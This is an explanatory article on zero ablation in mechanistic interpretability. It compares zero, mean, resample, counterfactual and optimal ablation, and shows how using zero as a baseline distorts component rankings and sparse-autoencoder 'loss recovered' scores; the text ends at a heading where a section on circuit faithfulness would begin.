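# Zero ablation as a worst-case baseline in mechanistic interpretability, and when it is not the worst case

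## What zero ablation does, and two meanings of "worst case"

Zero ablation is a technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained neural network performs and which of its parts perform them. The researcher replaces the output of one part with zeros while the network runs, then measures how much worse the network does at some task. A large drop in performance counts as evidence that the network needs that part. Ablation is the general term for disabling part of a network in an experiment, and *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) calls zeroing its most common form.

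Researchers also use zero as a reference point. If zeroing a part leaves the model at 20% accuracy, they treat 20% as the lowest accuracy that losing the part could cause. "Worst case" here can mean that the zeroed part passes on no information about the input, which is true. It can also mean that no other replacement value would have hurt the model more, which is often false.

### Components, the residual stream and the logit difference

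Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the network to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network gave the actual next token a low probability.

The computation between the token and the logits can be pictured as a running sum, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The sum starts as a list of numbers representing the token. Each layer computes something from the sum and adds the result back in, and the logits come from the final total. Attention layers consist of several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers work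 on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer act in parallel and that each adds its own term to the stream, so a researcher can isolate a head's contribution and replace it. Researchers can do the same with an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of activations, which are the numbers the network computes along the way. "Component" refers to any of these, including heads.

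To see what a component does for a task, one needs a measure of performance. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model completes with "Rome". The logit difference is the logit for the right answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one, here Rome minus Paris, so it is positive when the logit for Rome is higher. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most because components contribute to it additively, so a component that always adds 1 to the difference gets a score of 1 whatever the other components do. Probabilities don't add up this way. By their estimate, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

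### Overwriting a component

Activation patching means overwriting a component's activation during a run with a value from somewhere else. In the usual version there are three runs:

1. The clean run, on "The Colosseum is in". The model answers Rome.
2. The corrupted run, on "The Louvre is in". The model answers Paris, and the researcher saves the component's activation.
3. The patched run, on the Colosseum prompt again, but with the saved Louvre activation written over the component's own.

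If the answer in the patched run moves towards Paris, the component carried information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a component that handles only those shared features has much the same output in either run, and patching it changes little. Researchers also patch in the other direction, writing clean activations into the corrupted run to see which ones restore the answer "Rome".

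The main kinds of ablation differ in where the replacement value comes from.

- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a stated set of inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the value it takes on another, randomly drawn input.
- Counterfactual ablation replaces it with its value on a matched input that differs only in what the task depends on, as the Louvre prompt does.

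Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call a replacement a total ablation if its value is statistically independent of the current input. Zero, mean and resample ablation all qualify. Counterfactual ablation does not, since the researcher builds the matched prompt from the original one and it keeps most of the same words. (Li and Janson's own proposal, optimal ablation, uses the constant that leaves the loss lowest.)

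### How zero became the default

Researchers use zero ablation in large part because it is convenient. It needs only the model, whereas mean ablation needs a dataset to average over and counterfactual ablation needs a matched prompt for every input. Li and Janson point out that for some tasks a suitable pair may be difficult or impossible to find. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) lists zero ablation as the simplest option to implement, and Elhage and colleagues write of ordinary ablation, "simply multiply it by zero and we're done".

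Zero ablation takes about one line of code, but that line has to be in the right place. A transformer multiplies each head's result by an output matrix before adding it to the residual stream. After that step the contributions of all the heads are mixed, so no slice of the resulting vector belongs to one head. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive implementation with a corrected one that zeroes the head before the multiplication, on GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. The two sets of per-head effects were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Interpreting a zero-ablation result therefore requires first knowing which vector the experimenter zeroed.

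The other reason is precedent in neuroscience and network pruning. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal can no longer do after a lesion, and zeroing looks like the same experiment on a network. Engineers had also been pruning networks for years, removing units to make the networks smaller and faster, before Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied the practice to attention heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They zeroed the output of one head at a time and measured the model again. In a translation model, only 8 of the 96 heads they tabulated changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when removed. They then removed up to 20% of that model's heads, and 40% of the heads in the language model BERT, with no noticeable loss. A reviewer of the paper for the NeurIPS conference (2019) remarked that few translation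 researchers would have thought of dropping heads after training, but that people in network pruning knew the idea very well.

Zero is the right value for pruning. A deleted head adds nothing to the sum, so zeroing a head gives the same model as pruning it, and the measured drop is the effect of deleting the head. Some interpretability work deliberately measures this effect. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) calls its zeroing an "intentionally aggressive removal test" and treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. Most interpretability researchers instead want to know what the component was contributing on the task, which the drop from deleting it may not show.

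The belief that zero is the harshest choice came later, and it has some empirical support. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the field regards zero ablation as more "aggressive" than mean ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing most of the connections in the larger models reduced accuracy to below 0.4%, while mean ablation preserved far more of it. Earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in image classifiers. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, they chose to fix units at zero because fixing them at their mean did more damage.

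### One curve, two claims

A formula from Li and Janson makes the disagreement easier to state. Take a model M, a component A and inputs X drawn from the task. Write M_A(X, a) for the model's output on X when the researcher holds A at the value a. The expected loss is then

g(a) = E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where L measures how far the ablated model's output lies from the intact model's output on the same input, and E averages over inputs. (Many researchers compare with the correct answers instead, which changes the numbers but not the argument.) For a single neuron one can draw g as a curve, with the replacement value along the bottom and the damage up the side. For a head, a is a whole vector and the curve becomes a landscape. Zero ablation reports g(0), the height at one point.

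The no-information claim concerns what the replacement reveals about X. If a is the same for every input, the later layers can't get any information about the input from it. This is true of any constant, whether it is 0, 7 or the mean, so it doesn't make zero special. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but concedes that zero is an arbitrary value to the model and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral.

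The greatest-damage claim is that g(0) is the maximum of g. The definition of zero ablation doesn't guarantee this, because it only sets the point at which g is evaluated, and the shape of g depends on the trained network. Morcos and colleagues had in effect already found an exception. In their networks, replacing activations with their mean, which is also a constant, reduced accuracy more than replacing them with zero.

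Every constant removes the same information, but the damage varies with the constant. Li and Janson explain this by splitting the damage into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input, and it is equally complete for every constant. Spoofing occurs when the replacement value makes later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or pushes them into a state that no training input produced. The amount of spoofing depends on the value, and it can be large or small at zero.

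Their proof that no total ablation can do less damage than the best constant can be reversed to show that none can do more damage than the worst constant. Resample ablation draws a random value, independent of the current input, so its expected loss is an average of g over the values the component normally takes, and this average cannot exceed the maximum of g. If g(0) were the maximum, resample ablation could never do more damage than zero ablation on the same inputs with the same loss. One reliable case where it does is enough to refute the claim that zero ablation does the most damage for that component.

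### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose the Rome-minus-Paris logit difference is 1 + a, where a is the component's output and the 1 comes from the rest of the model. On the Colosseum prompt, a is 2, so the difference is 3. Zeroing the component lowers it to 1, and the model still answers Rome. A researcher who assumes zero ablation is the worst case will conclude that the model would answer correctly whatever the component's output. But on the Louvre prompt, a is −2. Substituting that value into the Colosseum run lowers the difference to −1, which changes the answer to Paris.

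This compares single runs, but g is an average, so we still need to calculate it. Suppose the task consists of the two prompts in equal numbers, and Rome and Paris are the only possible answers. We use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for L. It is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they are identical.

| Component held at | Rome minus Paris | Loss on Colosseum prompt | Loss on Louvre prompt | g(a) |
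|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.66 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| −2 | −1 | 1.07 | 0 | 0.54 |

Zero does the least damage of the three. It is close to the best constant, which is about −0.55 and gives a loss of 0.28. Moving a further out in either direction makes g grow without limit, so this model has no worst value until we specify which values are allowed.

The result in this example depends on 2 and −2 lying on either side of zero. If the score is instead a − 7, and the component outputs 10 on the Colosseum prompt and 6 on the Louvre prompt, the intact model still scores 3 and −1. But zeroing the component now gives −7, far below either of those scores. So the damage from zero ablation depends a good deal on where zero lies among the values the component usually takes.

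*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that average activations were very close to zero, around 0.0001 or smaller, in most of the language models it tested, but often differed significantly from zero in GPT-2. An average near zero doesn't prove that zero lies between the two values that matter for a given task, but it makes the first version of the toy more plausible. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found a result much like that version's when scoring circuits, small sets of components meant to carry out a task. With counterfactual values written in, the baseline accuracy was 0, so the model was reliably wrong. With zeros it was about 0.5, which is chance, and the scores needed correcting for it.

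### Direct and total effect

So far, the toy example has nothing downstream of the component. In a real transformer, every later layer reads from the residual stream and may change its output when an earlier component changes. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching a component usually affects everything after it, and that isolating a single route requires path patching, where the new value reaches only one chosen target.

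Suppose we add a later component B, so that the score is 1 + a + b, where b = 1 − a/2. On the Colosseum prompt, a is 2, so b is 0 and the score is still 3. The direct effect of the first component is what it adds straight to the score. We measure it by setting a to zero while holding b at 0. The score falls from 3 to 1, so the direct effect is 2. The total effect is the change in the score when B can respond. Setting a to zero then raises b to 1, and the score falls only to 2, so the total effect is 1. B has made up for half of the loss, a pattern known as self-repair.

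B could just as easily add to the drop instead of offsetting it. With b = a/2, the clean score is 4 and the direct effect is still 2, but zeroing the first component also lowers B's contribution, so the total effect is 3. An ordinary zero ablation measures only the total effect, so a small drop can mean that the component did little, or that it did a lot and something later compensated. Both effects also depend on the replacement value. In the self-repair example, using −2 instead of 0 doubles the direct effect to 4 and the total effect to 2.

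## Choosing the replacement value: zero, mean, resampled, counterfactual or optimal

The same component, in the same model and on the same task, can look vital or irrelevant depending on what the researcher replaces it with. A sensible choice depends on what the ablation should measure. Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done on the task without the component. To answer this, the researcher compares the ablated model's outputs with the intact model's on the task's own inputs, changing only the component's value and not retraining the model. The replacement must carry no information about the current input, and "could have done" means the best result possible under these conditions. If two replacements both remove all the information and one does more damage, the extra damage can't come from the missing information.

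### Deletion and spoofing

This kind of extra damage is called spoofing, while the damage from deletion is the same for every constant. Some spoofing occurs because the replacement value conflicts with what the remaining components have written to the residual stream. Later layers then receive a combination that never occurred in training, so they were not trained to handle it.

The two versions of the Rome-and-Paris toy model show how much the two effects can differ. On the Colosseum and Louvre prompts, the component outputs 2 and −2 in the first version and 10 and 6 in the second, but it carries the same information in both. The table gives the average loss over the two prompts, measured as before.

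| Replacement | Outputs 2 and −2 | Outputs 10 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Mean | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Resampled | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Counterfactual (the other prompt's value) | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Zero | 0.32 | 3.89 |

Only the bottom row differs between the two versions. Ablating with the best constant does 0.28 of damage in both. Zero ablation does almost the same damage in the first version, but 3.6 more in the second. Spoofing therefore accounts for about 93% of the zero-ablation damage in the second version, even though the component is no more informative there than in the first.

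The counterfactual row is high because, with only two prompts, the counterfactual value always points to the wrong city. Using that value is a good test of whether the component carries information about the landmark, but it overstates the effect of merely removing that information.

### Why no total ablation does less damage than the best constant

Li and Janson call an ablation partial if its replacement value can depend on the current input, as in counterfactual ablation, and total if it cannot. Adding random noise to a component's own output is also partial, because the result still depends on the original output.

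Optimal ablation holds the component at the constant where the expected loss g is lowest:

a* = argmin over a of g(a)

The intact model has zero loss because it is compared with itself, so g(a) is also the loss gap, the amount by which ablation raises the loss. We write Δ_opt for g(a*), the gap under optimal ablation.

The replacement value R may be random, as in resample ablation, or fixed, as in zero ablation. Li and Janson prove that every other total ablation has a gap at least as large as optimal ablation's.

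1. The loss gap is an average over both inputs and replacements: Δ = E[ L( M_A(X, R), M(X) ) ].
2. We can take this average in two stages, first over inputs with R held at some value a, and then over the values of R.
3. R is independent of X, so knowing that R equals a tells us nothing about which input we have. The inputs in the first stage therefore have their usual distribution, and the first-stage average is just g(a). This gives Δ = E[ g(R) ].
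4. No value of g is below g(a*), so an average of values of g can't be below it either. Hence Δ ≥ Δ_opt.

The proof fails at step 3 for partial ablations. In the toy model, if the counterfactual value is −2, the prompt must be the Colosseum one, so the first-stage average covers one prompt instead of two. A partial ablation can therefore give a Δ above or below Δ_opt. In the extreme case, the replacement is the component's own value, which depends completely on the input and leaves the model's output unchanged.

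The proof gives g(0) ≥ g(a*), so the damage from zero ablation is at least g(a*). Reversing the proof shows only that the damage is at most the maximum of g, and g need not reach its maximum at zero.

The result also splits any measured gap Δ into Δ_opt and the excess Δ − Δ_opt. The excess is all spoofing, because a* removes the same information as any other constant and does less harm. Δ_opt may also include some spoofing, since any value the component can take may affect later layers as if it carried information about the input. Δ_opt is therefore only an upper bound on deletion.

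In practice the researcher must search for a*. Li and Janson start from the component's mean on the task and improve it by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step method used to train the network. If the search stops early or gets stuck, the measured gap is too large.

A small optimal gap doesn't show that the component is useless. Suppose a head raises the scores of all city names on every prompt in a task about cities. The best constant will preserve that boost, so the gap measures only the effect of what the head does differently from prompt to prompt. Deleting the head would remove the boost too, which could hurt the model badly.

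### Five replacements on one task

Li and Janson measured how much these ablation methods differ in GPT-2 small, using a standard test called the indirect-object task. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". They ablated attention heads and MLP layers one at a time. For the counterfactual prompts, they replaced the names with random distinct ones. They also tried a counterfactual mean, which averages the component's output over those altered prompts.

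| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zeroing did about nine times as much damage as the best constant, compared with three times for the mean and between five and six times for resampling. So for half of the components, spoofing made up at least 89% of the zero-ablation damage. Zeroing is therefore usually harsh on this task, mostly for reasons other than lost information. However, these medians don't rule out individual components for which resampling or the mean does more damage than zeroing. They also give a head that hardly matters the same weight as one the task depends on.

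The last column matters more for finding out which components are important. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the components identically. Zero ablation agrees with counterfactual ablation much less than any other method does, so its extra damage varies between components and changes their ranking, and dividing by a constant would not correct it. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the reference because its replacement value comes from a closely matched prompt and so is rarely inconsistent with the rest of the residual stream. Even a reader who doubts that choice can take the table as evidence that zero ablation is the outlier among the methods.

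The gaps remain when many components are ablated at once, as when researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections on the same task. Ablating the rest of the network with optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation.

The choice of replacement value also affected Li and Janson's verdict on a circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade one. Under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections cut the loss by 84–85%. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing from the ablated parts had made the handmade circuit look much worse than it was. One objection is that fitted constants give a circuit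 extra adjustable parameters, which may account for some of its performance. Li and Janson limit this by fitting one constant per component instead of one per connection, but the objection still has some force when a circuit leaves out most of the network.

### When zero and the mean agree

An appendix to *Thinking Sparks!* writes a head's output as the sum of two parts:

output = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δ(x) is the difference between its output on prompt x and that average. Mean ablation removes δ and keeps μ, whereas zero ablation removes both. The two should have similar effects when μ is close to zero, or when removing δ does so much damage that also removing μ adds little.

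The second situation may explain a result in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026). Bair, Xu and colleagues zeroed random subsets of attention heads, then used regression on the resulting drops in performance to look for small groups of heads that particular skills depend on. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, they then ablated the five that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

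| Ablation of the five heads | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General language tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

Zero ablation did slightly more damage than mean ablation on both maths tests, but the differences are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Two of the five heads account for most of the GSM8K drop, and earlier work had found that one of them attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. The output of such heads has to change with every problem, so no constant can replace it, and it makes sense that the choice of constant matters little. However, Bair and colleagues found the heads with zero ablation and then checked them with mean ablation, so a search that used mean ablation from the start might have found different heads.

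*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a similar check on a larger scale. Its main experiments zero whole circuits across six tasks and five models. Repeating them with mean ablation did not change the conclusions.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* suggests that the choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. For each of 67 grammatical patterns, the researchers found the 1% of units in the residual stream that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They ablated those units and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the seven models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The researchers explain the pattern by the average activations, which were near zero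 in the five models but often not in GPT-2.

However, the "mean" in this experiment was a single number, averaged over all units in all layers, and the researchers set every ablated unit to it. In the five models, this number was so close to zero that the results were almost bound to match those of zero ablation. A unit whose own average is 3, for example, would have been set to nearly zero. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about ordinary mean ablation, which uses each component's own average.

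In the same experiment's control condition, zeroing a random 1% of units lowered accuracy by 1.68 points on average, while setting random units to the mean lowered it by 5.82. For the grammar units, the two methods gave nearly the same drop, 7.61 and 7.88. Ablating the grammar units therefore lowered accuracy by about 6 points more than ablating random ones under zero ablation, but only about 2 points more under mean ablation. The extra damage from mean-ablating random units probably came from GPT-2 and Gemma, since the two methods gave almost the same results in the other models. Setting units to a nonzero constant can thus do more harm than zeroing them, as Morcos and colleagues had found in image classifiers.

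### When the choice decides the result

Massive activations are the clearest example of a component with a large μ and almost no δ. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of a language model's activations are many thousands of times larger than the rest and stay nearly the same whatever the input. Setting these activations to zero ruined the model's performance, while setting them to their mean barely changed it.

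An activation that hardly varies carries almost no information about the input, so deletion does little damage and nearly all the harm from zeroing comes from spoofing. Later layers rely on the activation's value as a fixed offset added to their input. A researcher who ranked activations by the damage from zero ablation would put these nearly constant ones at the top, and could easily conclude that they carry the most important information in the network.

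The choice of replacement value can also reverse a finding about a single head. In May 2026 a hobbyist described an experiment on one layer of Gemma-2-2B that used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one head in the layer cut that feature's activity by 57%, which seemed to show that the head drove the feature. Replacing the head's output with its mean instead raised the activity by 7%. None of the other reported heads cut the feature's activity under mean ablation.

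The head may not drive the feature, and zeroing it may only have removed a constant the feature needed. Mean ablation could also have missed a real effect, because the hobbyist took the mean over the test prompts, which all contained a repeated word. If the head signals the repetition on every prompt, that signal is part of μ and mean ablation leaves it in place. Taking the mean over text without repetitions would distinguish between the two explanations. The experiment is small and nobody appears to have replicated it, so it shows how a conclusion can flip, but not how often this happens. Ablating another head reduced a second feature in the same layer by about 30% under both methods, so some head-to-feature links do pass both tests.

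Li and Janson found something comparable when they looked for the layers that retrieve facts in GPT-2 XL. The standard procedure hides the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores the original activations a few layers at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. Earlier researchers hid the subject by adding random noise to the vectors that represent it, whereas Li and Janson replaced those vectors with a fitted constant. The intact model gave the right answer a probability of 30.6%. Noise lowered this to 12.3% and the constant to 8.7%, which fits the idea that noise only partly ablates the subject and leaves some information about it.

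The important attention layers also appeared to be few with the constant, whereas with noise many layers appeared to help a little. When five neighbouring layers were restored at a time, at the last word of the prompt, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability with noise and 42.6% with the constant. Groups in the middle of the network recovered an average of 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant.

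### Zero as a deliberately harsh test

Some researchers choose zero despite knowing its drawbacks. *Thinking Sparks!* studied attention heads that become active when developers train a model to reason step by step, and tested how benchmark scores change when a group of those heads is switched off completely. Losing μ is part of the effect that such a test should measure. The paper also gives a practical reason for not using the mean, which is that a useful mean needs a reference set of prompts with matching structure, and solutions to maths problems vary too much in length, content and stage of reasoning to provide one.

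The researchers tried mean ablation in a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They ablated five heads linked to reasoning and, separately, five that were already active before reasoning training. Ablating either group lowered the score on a set of competition maths problems from about 60 to about 50, and the researchers took the similar drops as a reason to prefer zero ablation.

That last step is weak. Two groups of heads may have the same effect under mean ablation because they are equally needed, in which case the larger difference under zero ablation would be wrong. Spoofing also separates groups of heads, according to how far their average outputs lie from zero. In the paper's main results on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the competition score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing a group linked to trivia questions lowered it to 0, along with the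 scores on all three other benchmarks. It seems unlikely that the trivia heads held all of the model's mathematical knowledge, so spoofing may explain part of that drop.

Zeroing didn't reliably lower the score either, as a worst-case baseline should. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics exam, from 40.0 to 53.3. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is about four problems, and chance may explain some of it.

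The general objection to zero ablation is that zero is an arbitrary value for the network. If a head's output is never close to zero, later layers were never trained on a residual stream without that head's usual offset.

Bair and colleagues report a possible example. They found that a few heads in the first two layers mattered for almost every task, and they call these universal heads. Zeroing one of them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's scores by 81.3 points on maths and 37.9 points on general language tests. The model gave very low likelihoods to every option in multiple-choice questions, repeated a single sentence in its maths answers and filled its code answers with strings of backticks. Bair and colleagues suggest that universal heads support functions the model needs to produce coherent text. Zeroing a head could also cause these symptoms by putting later layers in an unfamiliar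 state. Mean ablation would help distinguish the two explanations, but the paper's comparison of zero and mean ablation covers only the five maths heads.

Zero ablation is more informative with a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares the drop from zeroing a circuit with the drop from zeroing a random set of components that has the same number of heads and MLP layers. Subtracting the random set's drop from the circuit's removes the harm that zeroing any such set would do. It doesn't remove all the spoofing, since the circuit's components may have larger averages than the random ones.

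The paper also zeroes the circuits of other tasks, which is a stricter comparison than zeroing random components. For circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers and found with one of the paper's two methods, zeroing a task's own circuit did only 0.7 points more damage than zeroing the circuits of unrelated tasks. Those circuits had mostly passed the test against random components. A large drop under zero ablation can therefore be real, and larger than the drop from a random control, but still be weak evidence about the task in question.

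### Matching the value to the question

Among the alternatives to zero, mean ablation takes little compute because it needs only one pass over a dataset. Resampling needs a second run for each input, and optimal ablation needs a search for every component or set of components. Running both zero and mean ablation on the few components that support a conclusion also takes little compute, and a large disagreement between them is a sign that the result depends heavily on the replacement value. Any report of mean ablation should state which prompts were averaged and whether each component received its own mean.

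| Question | Replacement | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if we delete this part from the model for good? | Zero | Reading the drop as a measure of information |
| How much does the task depend on what this part conveys about each input? | Optimal, or the mean if a search costs too much | Missing anything the part does on every prompt in the set |
| Does this part carry one particular fact, such as the landmark? | Counterfactual | A poorly matched prompt changes other things too |
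| Does it matter which of its normal values this part takes? | Resampled | A normal value can still clash with the rest of the input |
| What does this part contribute on every prompt of this kind? | The mean over prompts of a different kind | The two sets may differ in more ways than intended |
| What is the most damage this part could do? | None of the five | Taking zero as the answer without searching other values |

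## Turning the result into a score: what happens when zero ablation marks the bottom of the scale

A raw loss means little without something to compare it with, so researchers often rescale it. They give the intact model a score of 1 and the ablated model a score of 0, then see where a patched version of the model falls. With zero ablation at the bottom, the recovery score is

(L_zero − L_patched) / (L_zero − L_clean)

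L_clean is the intact model's loss, L_zero is its loss with a component zeroed, and L_patched is its loss with that component replaced by the patch being tested. The score, (L_zero − L_patched) / (L_zero − L_clean), is the share of the zero-ablation damage that the patch avoids, so it depends on how much zeroing raises the loss as well as on how good the patch is.

### Loss recovered

The score is most common in work on sparse autoencoders, which approximate a model's activation as a weighted sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. To test the approximation, researchers substitute it for the original activation and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. They call the resulting recovery score "loss recovered".

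The usual definition goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), Anthropic's paper on learning such dictionaries. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) kept it in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, which compared a new design, the Gated SAE, with the standard one. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them said they had used zero mostly for continuity with Anthropic's work. Zero was also a little easier to explain, since with a mean they would have had to say which data it came from.

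The losses in this table are invented to show how the score behaves.

| Reference | Clean loss | Loss with reconstruction | Reference loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, where zeroing is catastrophic | 2 | 3 | 13 | 91% |
| Mean, same reconstruction | 2 | 3 | 6 | 75% |
| Zero, where zeroing barely hurts | 2.00 | 2.06 | 2.05 | −20% |

The top two rows describe the same reconstruction with different references. The reconstruction in the bottom row adds only 0.06 to the loss, compared with 1 in the other rows, but gets by far the worst score. If its loss were 2.04 instead of 2.06, the score would rise from −20% to 20%. The score is unstable when the reference barely raises the loss, because the denominator is then close to zero.

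In a real model, zero ablation can barely raise the loss at one site and greatly raise it at another. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list a clean loss of 1.9699 for the language model Pythia-2.8B. Zeroing the output of attention layer 28 raises the loss to 1.9760, while zeroing the residual stream at the same layer raises it to 27.8663. A reconstruction that added 0.01 to the loss would therefore score 99.96% on the residual stream and −64% on the attention layer.

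Zeroing the residual stream can also make a model's predictions worse than uniform guessing. Gemma-7B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and giving them all the same probability would produce a loss of about 12.45. Zeroing its residual stream at layer 13 produces a loss of 30.36. If that loss marks the bottom of the scale, a reconstruction that reduced the model to uniform guessing would still score 64%.

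### Objections and alternatives

A reader raised this problem in the discussion of Gated SAEs, arguing that GPT-2 would probably recover 90% of GPT-4's loss on this scale, although it has only a tiny fraction of GPT-4's abilities. A co-author agreed that zero was a dubious reference and preferred the mean, especially for the residual stream. But he considered the issue irrelevant to the paper because it only compared Gated SAEs with standard ones.

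That defence holds for comparisons at one place in one model. L_zero and L_clean are then fixed, so the score is a linear function of L_patched, and using another reference would change the scores but not the ranking of the autoencoders. The defence doesn't help a reader judge whether 98% is good, or whether an autoencoder for an MLP layer is better than one for the residual stream. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede both points in an appendix, where they consider two alternatives.

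One alternative is to put mean ablation at the bottom of the scale. An autoencoder with no active features outputs a constant that is usually close to the average activation, so it should score about 0. It does with a mean reference, but with a zero reference it scores higher because it supplies the average. The mean can be a poor reference too. At the last attention layer of Gemma-7B, zeroing raised the loss from 2.54 to 3.08, while mean ablation lowered it below 2.54. A mean reference would make the denominator negative there, so better reconstructions would get lower scores. With the zero reference, some autoencoders at this site scored above 1. The researchers traced this to a mismatch between the autoencoders' training text and Gemma's own, so the high scores did not indicate unusually good reconstructions.

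The other alternative is to report the raw increase in loss, as the same group did in later work. This avoids the unstable denominator and allows comparisons between different parts of a model, but it doesn't show how serious an increase of 0.1 is. Reducing a loss from 2.0 to 1.5 generally takes far more training than reducing it from 5.0 to 4.5, so equal increases can represent very different amounts of lost ability.

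Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore proposed measuring the damage by how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the patched one. When they substituted their autoencoder of 16 million features into GPT-4, it scored 98.2% on the scale with zero ablation at the bottom, but the loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

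The two figures are compatible because they use different scales. Suppose training with a tenth of the compute raises a model's loss by 0.5. If the clean loss is 2, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.5, and the zero-ablated loss is 13, then the loss recovered is 95% and the equivalent compute is 10%. Raising the zero-ablated loss to 30 would increase the loss recovered to 98% but leave the equivalent compute at 10%.

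The compute measure requires a series of smaller models and a reliable curve relating their compute to their loss. A co-author of the Gated SAE paper thought it was a useful supplement to loss recovered, but one that took a lot of resources. Others replied that small models need little compute compared with the model under study, and that many model families already include them. He had also objected that the measure would not transfer between parts of a model, but withdrew the objection after someone pointed out that compute figures can be rescaled in the same way as losses.

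### What recent work reports

Zero remains a common reference. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a widely shared set of tests for sparse autoencoders, uses it for its cross-entropy score and gives the range as 0 to 1, though the formula can produce values outside that range, as the −20% example shows. It also reports the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and patched models' outputs, which needs no ablated reference. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both define their scores by zeroing, and the latter zeroes the whole residual stream. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) instead reports the raw increase in loss, which it calls the splice cost.

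High scores can also be too close together to be useful. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with training budgets spanning a hundredfold range all recovered between 97.9% and 99.7% of the loss. Automated ratings of how interpretable their features were varied much more, from 0.648 to 0.844.

A better reference would not fix every problem with these scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which one half of the network stayed frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only modestly worse on both the loss and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is not scored against zero ablation, so that reference cannot inflate it. The result therefore suggests that even a good reconstruction is weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

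Variance explained, another standard measure, can mislead for much the same reason as a catastrophic zero reference. It compares the reconstruction error with the total variance of the activations, which massive activations can make enormous. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 99.9% of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B. Their autoencoders reproduced this direction almost perfectly and so explained 99.96% of the total variance, but they missed 33.0% of the variance in the other directions. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the reported error understates the error in the other directions by a factor of about 1/(1 − w).

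### The circuit version

Researchers score circuits with a similar formula, usually called faithfulness:

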